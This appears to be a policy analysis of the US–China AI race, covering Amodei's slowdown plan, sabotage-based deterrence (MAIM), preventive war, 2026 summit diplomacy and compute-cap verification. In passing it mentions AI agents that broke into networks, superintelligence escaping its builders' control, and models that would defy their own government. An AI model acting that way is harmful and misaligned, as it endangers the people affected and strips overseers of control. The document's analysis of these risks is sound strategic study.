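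Alexander considers a worse case, in which ten rules each add 10 per cent to the cost of training. Together they would double that cost and use up a six-month lead. He is therefore right about the rules that legislatures were debating in 2025, but his argument does not show that a compute lead would allow a slowdown long enough to satisfy Amodei.

### Would American leaders use the time for caution?

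The US government has mostly treated a lead as something to extend. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's biggest risk on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy 2026) objects to slowing down for the same reason. President Trump showed no interest in slowing down either, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026).

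According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies in his second essay that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. This reply is strong for measures that delay development by days or weeks, but for a delay of a year it depends on controls that have not yet produced the lead expected of them.

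Competition among American companies could use up the lead even if the government favoured caution. A laboratory that is six months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival loses first place after a two-month pause. The second step of the plan is meant to prevent this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to it. But Leicht warns that the risk would barely fall if even one major developer refused, and companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

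Embedded evaluators would help companies trust one another, but they cannot enforce anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. The November proposal calls for a federal law, which would partly address this objection if Congress passed one.

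### How it looks from Beijing

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) observes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead.

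This complaint has some merit, because China would feel the loss of chips at once but could only guess whether the United States was slowing down. As *America First* points out, laboratories can release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work as much. From outside, a company that had slowed down would look much like one that was keeping its best models to itself. The evaluators could tell the difference, but Chinese officials would have to trust reports from people working inside American companies.

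Better verification is the obvious remedy. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to pace automated AI research. Singer thinks the science of verification is still at an early stage. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Singer also thinks China's position may change if its companies start to see catastrophic risks in their own models.

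### What counts as a lead?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what Amodei means by a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and weapons. The military value of a lead depends on whether it creates a specific gap, such as an ability to attack networks that the other side cannot defend, and whether that gap lasts beyond the next model release. Alexander similarly thinks China plans to stay one or two years behind in models and win by applying them better.

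A six-month lead on tests of model quality does not mean a six-month lead in drones or cyber defence, so nobody can say exactly when a slowdown would become dangerous. But this also weakens the case for racing, because it suggests that slowing the best models need not slow everything else. The United States could delay its next model and still put existing ones to work.

Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China believe it is running out of time to act. A slowdown that China could verify would ease that fear by showing that American capabilities were growing more slowly. A hidden slowdown combined with much tighter chip controls would probably make the fear worse.

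### Has any laboratory slowed down?

Anthropic has slowed down a little. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

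Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all progress stopped for six weeks, that would use up 15 to 46 per cent of the three-to-nine-month lead over China. But Anthropic has delayed only one stage of the work, so the loss is smaller.

Anthropic has also adopted its own 14-day waiting period, far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would gain at most 84 days over six generations of models, assuming that research halts during each wait. If research continues at half speed, the gain is 42 days. Häggström argues that a company that fears catastrophe should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may be extended.

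Other developers show less sign of restraint. The day before Amodei's second essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement.

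## The threat to sabotage or attack a leader's AI project

Amodei's plan relies on the leading power to slow itself down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the leader's rivals to stop it by force. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is the best-known argument that a large lead in AI is dangerous, though they also think the fear of sabotage could keep the peace.

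### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If one state is about to build superintelligence on its own, its rivals are in danger whether or not it can control the AI. If it keeps control, it may soon have weapons that nobody else can resist, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. If it loses control, the AI may threaten every country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable the project before it is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not help, since an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia.

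A rival would begin with espionage to learn how far the project had got. It could then escalate to covert sabotage of the training, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step does more damage and carries a greater risk of war.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage or attack is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If each power expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop the project itself, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

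The threat works only while AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are, because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They want governments to keep their projects visible and vulnerable to one another, and eventually to supplement spying and sabotage with agreed inspections.

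They would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. At that point a short lead could become a huge one. If progress became ten times as fast, for example, a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace.

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

A missile launch is a single, unmistakable event, so its victim knows when to respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps, and that a leader can keep adding compute without any one addition seeming to justify a war. Even a rival that can see a data centre may not know what its models can do.

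Poor visibility could also cause an unnecessary attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a warning from an earlier essay, written with two RAND colleagues, that each power would watch the other with near paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without their proposal. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. If warnings fail, a rival can use mild sabotage to show the leader that it has crossed a line.

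An attack on the power grid is a weak comparison because everyone recognises it as hostile, whereas training a better model is ordinary business. A vague threat against ordinary business is harder to interpret and easier to dismiss as a bluff. The line at autonomous research has also blurred in 2026, as AI systems take over more of the work inside the leading laboratories. An outsider would struggle to tell when that work had stopped depending on humans.

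David Abecassis, another critic, thinks autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years. If they are right, a rival would have time to act but would still have to decide on uncertain evidence.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a sudden leap. On this view, superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, in some fields years before others, and many of its benefits will have to wait for experiments and factories. There would then be no single moment when one country could achieve domination or its rival would have a reason to strike. Mazarr wrote early in 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei describes, so the argument now rests more on the slowness of factories and laboratories than on the slowness of AI itself.

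### Would sabotage stop the project?

Wildeford and Delaney think an attack might only delay the leader, which could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it underground. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even a very destructive attack could cause only a short delay. If a laboratory's compute quadruples every year, losing half its chips sets it back six months. That may be enough for a rival close behind to catch up, but not for one 15 months behind in compute.

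Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting every weak point would take time and money, so the threat slows the leader even if nobody carries it out. If the leader hardens its sites and refuses to talk, its rivals also learn something about its intentions. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that if China merely claimed to have tampered with American models, the United States might hesitate to trust them with military tasks.

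RAND critics quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja object that the threat gives the leader little reason to stop, because a state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival wrecks it. This would be a good objection if the project were only a weapon, but American data centres also serve paying customers. A government that gave up autonomous research could keep using the chips for everything else, so it would lose much more if a rival destroyed them.

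The attacks a rival could most easily get away with would achieve the least. Covert sabotage is deniable and states already do similar things, but it may delay the American project by only weeks. A missile strike on American soil might delay it much longer, but could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could also try to deter sabotage by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress.

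Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the ones before it are true:

- China would expect to lose its government or its status as a great power if only the United States had superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

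Multiplying the three probabilities, which are one researcher's guesses, gives about 25 per cent for the outcome in which sabotage leads to restraint. The same guesses imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. On these figures, the peaceful outcome is only about one and a half times as likely as the dangerous one.

### What a compute gap adds

A wide compute gap gives the lagging power more reason to want the leader's project stopped. A state with plenty of chips can hope to steal the leader's model and stay close behind, so it has much less need for sabotage. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models. Russia is further behind and can expect less from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals'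 projects nor steal their best models.

But a wide gap also makes it harder to change the balance by destroying chips. The table starts from rough totals for the end of 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents, and shows what different attacks would do.

| | American chips | Chinese chips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |
| Each side destroys 1 million | 29 | 4 | 7 to 1 |
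| Each side destroys half of the other's | 15 | 2.5 | 6 to 1 |
| China destroys half, with no retaliation | 15 | 5 | 3 to 1 |
| China destroys five-sixths, with no retaliation | 5 | 5 | 1 to 1 |

If China and the United States each destroyed the same amount of the other's compute, China would fall further behind. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, holds less than 4 per cent of American compute, so destroying it would barely change the ratio between the two countries. Washington could also respond by cutting off the chips that Chinese companies rent, which would widen the gap to about eight to one even without an attack on Chinese data centres. China would therefore gain more by disrupting a particular project at a critical moment, or by stopping the supply of new chips from Taiwan, than by a general attack on American compute.

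The United States, as the leader, has more to lose in one sense, because its data centres support much of its economy. If China attacked them, the United States could retaliate by destroying a larger share of China's chips than it had lost of its own. But a Chinese government that already expected to lose the race might not value those chips highly. To deter it, the United States would have to threaten something China valued more, which could turn a dispute about data centres into a general war.

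### When the leader is the attacker

RAND's research suggests that the leading power may be the more likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways pressure for preventive war might develop. They judged such a war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

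As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the RAND study names four things that affect the decision to attack:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the available forms of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or submission to its demands, is inevitable.

A state that already had AGI might be more willing to attack than a lagging power would be before anyone had built it. The lagging power would have to guess how much AGI will matter and risk a war based on that guess. A state with a monopoly on AGI would know what the technology could do and could use it to plan the attack. If that state were the United States, its rival would also have far fewer data centres to disable.

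American models lead Chinese ones by only three to nine months, so an American monopoly might be brief, and the United States might soon feel pressure to defend it. A larger compute lead would prolong the monopoly and ease that pressure, but it would also give China more reason to act before the monopoly began. Widening the gap might therefore change who is tempted to attack, and when, without making the race much safer overall.

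According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Clark concludes from this that people who persuade governments to take AGI seriously may also be making war more likely. A government that thinks it can adopt the technology later has less reason to fight over who gets it first.

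### The Manhattan Trap

Americans who want a race to superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. An AI that could overcome nuclear deterrence would threaten every other nuclear power, giving each a reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it might have more power than a democracy could check. If superintelligence would be less powerful than that, both these dangers and the need to build it first would be smaller.

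The argument changes the game used to model the race between the two states. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2.

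If the risk of preventive war or loss of control lowers the value of racing alone below 3, each state would rather hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Cooperation in a trust dilemma may last if each side can see that the other is keeping its word, without the outside penalty that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

Their argument is effective against people who accept all its assumptions, but a government might race for more modest reasons, such as economic growth or better cyber defence, and believe that its nuclear weapons would deter any attack. They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but so far it has been hard. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and use much of the same hardware to develop new ones, so a rival cannot simply look for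 a separate military project.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. Governments would have less reason to race or to attack, but only if they shared this doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation to racing and leave some room for "carefully crafted deterrence measures". They list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible if the likely winner cannot commit to leaving others alone.

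### Should data centres be hard to attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack, whereas the RAND study recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that no attacker could expect to succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

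Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on weapons that could survive a first strike. But those weapons only let their owner retaliate, whereas a protected superintelligence project might let its owner disarm everyone else. Protecting the leader's project could therefore reassure the leader but alarm its rival.

Whether a leader should harden its data centres against attack, for example by dispersing them, may depend on timing. Dispersal takes years, and a rival already considering an attack would have reason to act before the work was finished. Hardening is therefore safer if it begins while AI still seems too weak to be worth a war. If it begins near a breakthrough, rivals could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

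### Signals a rival might believe

Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. But this would mainly protect the leader, and the lagging power would still need to know what the leader will do with its AI afterwards. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival.

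A government can promise restraint without meaning it, so reassuring a rival may take a costly signal. Such a signal can work by revealing what the government wants or by changing what it would gain from breaking its word. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese attack would reduce the United States' payoff by 20, and that dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. China does not know which kind of government it faces and will attack unless it is reassured.

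The four kinds of signal in the table differ in when the United States pays and whether keeping its promise saves it money.

| Signal | When the United States pays | Size needed to hold back an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | no size works |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | no size works |
| Reducible cost | now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | more than 100 |
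| Tying hands | later, only if it breaks its promise | more than 100 |

Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals because an aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid an attack, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120, since trust would bring it both peace and the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make, and China couldn't tell them apart. The other two signals can work because the restrained government expects to keep its promise and so loses nothing, however large the penalty for breaking it.

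It is hard to find a penalty larger than 100. States usually commit themselves by making public promises, because breaking them would damage their reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Foreign governments normally punish cheating by refusing to cooperate next time, but a state that dominated all others might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

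The other main difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a restrained government may lose office or change its mind. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter a later government that wants to dominate.

The United States could instead try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Delaney mentions one possible method, writing a rule into AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments. Because the US government could train another model without the rule, the existing models would also have to prevent that. This would reassure China only if the models would defy their own government, which is close to the loss of control that both countries fear.

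Reassurance is more feasible if China is unsure whether it is in danger. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that AI could provide a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then trample China. The combined risk is 29 per cent, so China would attack if attacking carried only a 20 per cent risk of an equally bad outcome. If an American signal cut the chance of being trampled from 80 to 50 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 18 per cent and waiting would become the better choice. The signal would not have to be fully convincing, and if China expected to catch up eventually, the reassurance would need to last only until then.

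American statements about AI often raise that last figure. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. A Chinese official deciding how much to trust an American promise of restraint would have read both statements.

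## The US–China talks of 2026 and what a deal on compute would need

The American and Chinese governments started to talk about AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They set up a regular dialogue and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. By the American account, they also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. None of the reported terms limits how much compute either country may own or use.

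### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The May meeting mostly produced a new description of the relationship. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more practical dialogue. The technology analyst Paul Triolo was less positive. He wrote in DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, that the main purpose had been to renew a 2025 pledge against major new export controls, and that this did not appear to have happened.

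The two countries held the first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit a few days later, the leaders agreed to hold another round in November and to set up the incident channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two armed forces planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

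Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, broke into a Chinese hospital network, a warning within an hour might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But the company responsible might not yet know what its agents had done, and Washington might not want to reveal their capabilities.

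On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released its rule against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies. The meeting went ahead, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

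The understanding therefore rests on one American official's description. It would go further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the word "major" could exclude most cyberattacks, and an officer who spends ten seconds approving an AI-written plan is still involved in the decision.

It is also unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place in November as planned. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Bessent announcing a new dialogue, which could refer to either that round or the September agreement.

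Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably dominate, because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and decide what happens to their truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

### What Beijing wants from the talks

Fear of American AI seems to have become a real motive for China in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given a small number of users access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials first suspected American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. She says they then began to worry that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms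 and infrastructure exposed. Rules on misuse and a crisis channel would reduce that danger without requiring China to catch up first.

China also wants time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of strategic stability as an attempt to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls while China's economy is weak. Calm relations would give Chinese chipmakers more years to improve. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so Chinese negotiators can easily raise chip controls alongside AI safety.

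China's desire for standing is harder to separate from its other motives. A special channel between Washington and Beijing implies that only two countries matter in AI, which is flattering to China because it has only a sixth of the US's compute. Xi also met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng says Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The timing of the November rule gives a little evidence about which of these motives mattered. If Xi had been talking only to get relief from chip controls, three days' notice that they would be tightened would have been a good reason to cancel. He went ahead, so he probably valued the truce or the safety talks for other reasons, although cancelling would have been embarrassing while he was hosting a regional summit.

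### Does Beijing expect a decisive breakthrough?

China's reasons for attending summits matter less than whether its leaders think AI could soon give one country lasting dominance. A government that expected this by 2028 would have strong reasons to take risks now, while one that expected gradual progress could wait for its own factories to supply the chips it needs.

China probably does not expect the AI race to be decided by 2028, and the best evidence is its handling of Nvidia's H200. It has given up compute this year to build a stronger industry for 2030, whereas a government that expected the race to end within two years should want every chip it could get. According to Lee, Beijing delayed purchases while officials argued over whether they would deepen China's dependence on American technology. In November Bessent still complained of a "paucity of orders". Nvidia sold China about 80,000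 licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to late October, compared with the roughly 1.5 million AI chips it sells in an average quarter.

Beijing may instead have refused the chips because it expected Washington to cut off the supply at the worst moment. Refusing them would then have been prudent whatever Beijing thought about AI. Chinese companies were also using smuggled and rented chips, so the country was less restrained than its official purchases suggest.

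Lee describes Beijing as seeing AI agents both as a danger and as a chance to leap ahead, and expects it to pursue new rules and faster deployment at the same time. This suggests the government thinks AI is very important but still expects to compete. The fear of Mythos was about a specific gap in cyber defence, and Xi's repeated phrase about human control fits almost any view of how fast AI will improve. We don't know from this what Xi hears in private. On the public evidence, China's leaders are probably more worried about serious harm from American AI than they were a year ago, but there is little sign that they expect a single decisive breakthrough.

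### What Washington wants

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Before the September talks, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

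Bessent has been more interested in practical safeguards. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An alert system fits that view because it would reduce the risk of an accidental crisis without slowing any laboratory.

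Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A cap on compute with international inspectors would be close to what Kratsios ruled out.

Washington has trade reasons to keep talking too. American industry still needs Chinese rare earths. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, points out that farm exports are easier to agree on than chips and would help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

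### What the meetings reveal about the gap

The diplomacy of 2026 fits the view that a compute gap has a calming effect in one respect. China faced a gap of about six to one, saw the United States try to widen it, and responded with diplomacy instead of force. But China also had rare earths to bargain with, a nuclear arsenal, and a weak economy to protect, and any of these could explain its patience. The two governments had also held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under a different US president, so the current gap isn't needed to explain why they are talking.

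The record gives less support to the idea that a lead makes a country cautious. In the model in *Are We Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leading power is the one with good reason to slow down. But in 2026 China, the lagging power, pressed harder for safety cooperation, while the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action. The talks also only weakly support Anthropic's claim that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. China did talk, but neither side has yet agreed to give up much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit mainly for creating working groups that might stop disputes from escalating.

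### Equal caps, a fixed ratio or limits on uses

A deal that affected the race itself would have to limit how much compute each country has or what it does with that compute. Suppose that the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents and China has 5 million, roughly the totals for the end of 2026, and that the American stock would double every year without a deal.

| Deal | American compute (millions) | Chinese compute (millions) | What the United States gives up | What China gives up |
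|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps of 5 million | 5 | 5 | 25 million now, and all growth | all growth |
| Equal caps of 30 million | 30 | 5, free to reach 30 | all growth | nothing until it reaches 30 million |
| Freeze at six to one | 30 | 5 | all growth | all growth, and any hope of catching up |
| Six to one, with no ceiling | free to grow | one-sixth of the American total | a wider lead | any hope of catching up |
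| Limits on uses only | free to grow | free to grow | the banned uses | the banned uses, with no protection against a wider gap |

Equal caps of 5 million H100-equivalents would give China parity without having to compete for it, and no American government is likely to accept them. The United States would have to scrap or sell 25 million H100-equivalents, most of them owned by private companies. At an illustrative $15,000 each, they would be worth $375 billion. Caps of 30 million would be easier to accept at first, but they would make the American lead temporary. The United States would then be in relative decline, which in Powell's model gives a power a motive to act early.

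Freezing the compute ratio at 6 to 1 would resemble the naval ratio of 1922, but the gap would be much wider. The freeze's appeal to China would depend on whether Chinese planners expect the ratio in 2030 to be closer to 17 to 1 or 3 to 1, the extremes of Rhodium Group's scenarios.

A deal that limited the ratio of American to Chinese compute, but not the total, would constrain the United States more than it first appears. If American compute reached 240 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 and China's only 14 million, the ratio would be 17 to 1. To return to 6 to 1, Washington would have to let China obtain another 26 million, in practice by selling it chips, or hold the American total to 84 million by limiting its own companies. The deal would also do little to slow AI, because both countries could expand as fast as they liked provided they did so in proportion.

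Limits on how compute is used would require smaller concessions from the leader. The two countries might, for example, ban AI research that runs without human help and forbid any training run that uses more than 500,000 H100-equivalents at once. The largest American and Chinese training runs would then be the same size. But if each country used all its chips for training, the United States could still do 60 of these runs at a time and China only 10. The United States would also keep its advantage in inference compute.

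Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain why leading and lagging powers would want different deals. A lagging power prefers what they call a balance of power guarantee, such as a cap on compute or a duty to share the best models, because it keeps the leader from pulling too far ahead. A leading power prefers a sovereignty guarantee because it would let the leader keep most of the benefits of its lead. Under this guarantee, a state promises not to develop anything that would threaten other states' security, such as the ability to disarm their nuclear forces.

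The lagging power also has a reason to settle early, because it will have much less economic and military weight to bargain with later. But if it accepts a sovereignty guarantee now, the leader may still discover an unforeseen technology that defeats nuclear deterrence. This is the commitment problem again, so a promise about future weapons is worth little to China unless it comes with something harder to reverse.

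Aarne and Petrie suggest a mutual veto as one option. Each side's chips would need regular permission from the other to keep running, so either could shut down much of the other's AI without firing a missile. The veto is meant to give the lagging power leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology, and they don't expect states to use it often. They compare it to a less explosive form of MAIM. But a veto would also give both sides a new weapon in an ordinary crisis. The United States would have more to fear from it, because it has six times as many chips at stake and an economy that depends on them.

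The first serious deal is more likely to limit how compute is used than how much each country has, because Washington could sign it without ordering companies to shut down data centres, and because China's clearest recent fear is about one particular use, AI-driven cyberattacks. Such a deal would leave the compute gap unchanged.

### Rented chips, better algorithms and hidden stocks

China owns about 3.6 million H100-equivalents and rents another 1.4 million, which Washington could cut off. A freeze based on ownership would hold China to the chips it owns, so it would want either guaranteed access to the rented chips or the right to replace them with its own. American companies would object if Washington counted chips they had rented to foreign customers against the American total.

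Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware because they let the same chips do more. Suppose they triple what a chip can do each year. A cap of 5 million chips would then allow as much computing as 15 million of today's chips after one year and 45 million after two, so a cap slows progress without stopping it. A lead in algorithms would also give one side an advantage under equal caps. If American researchers were six months ahead on that trend, their chips would do about 1.7 times (the square root of three) as much as the same number of Chinese chips.

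Aarne and Petrie add that a cap on the size of training runs would leave a feedback loop in place. A state with more total compute could run more AI researchers, who would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI researchers. A cap on total compute would weaken that loop and be simpler to check, since inspectors would only have to track chips, not what they were doing.

A hidden stock of chips matters more when the limits are lower. Suppose China has secretly kept 1 million H100-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range for smuggling alone.

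| Declared compute, in millions (American, Chinese) | Declared ratio | Real ratio with 1 million hidden in China |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 5 | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The hidden chips would hardly change the balance under a freeze at today's levels. If both countries cut to 1 million chips, the same hidden chips would give China twice as much compute as the United States. The United States could cheat too, and it has more chips that could go uncounted. Deep cuts therefore need much better verification than a high ceiling does.

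A strict limit on training makes small hidden stocks of chips even more dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². Companies passed the upper limit by 2022. A thousand H100s, doing the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training at 40 per cent of their top speed, would reach it in about a month, so a state with a million hidden chips could break the limit with a thousand runs at once. According to the draft, better algorithms will also make models trained at the limit more capable than they are now, perhaps much more.

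### Counting chips

Researchers have proposed many mechanisms for checking and enforcing an AI agreement, some of which could be used much sooner than others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies these mechanisms, building on work such as a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues.

| Method | What an inspector could learn | Could it start soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' records and national declarations | how many chips each country should have | yes, if both governments cooperate |
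| Satellite images and power use | where the largest data centres are | yes |
| Random visits to data centres and chip factories | whether declared chips are where they should be | yes, but only with access to secret sites |
| Re-running samples of a data centre's work | whether chips did what their owner declared | not reliably, against a state that is trying to cheat |
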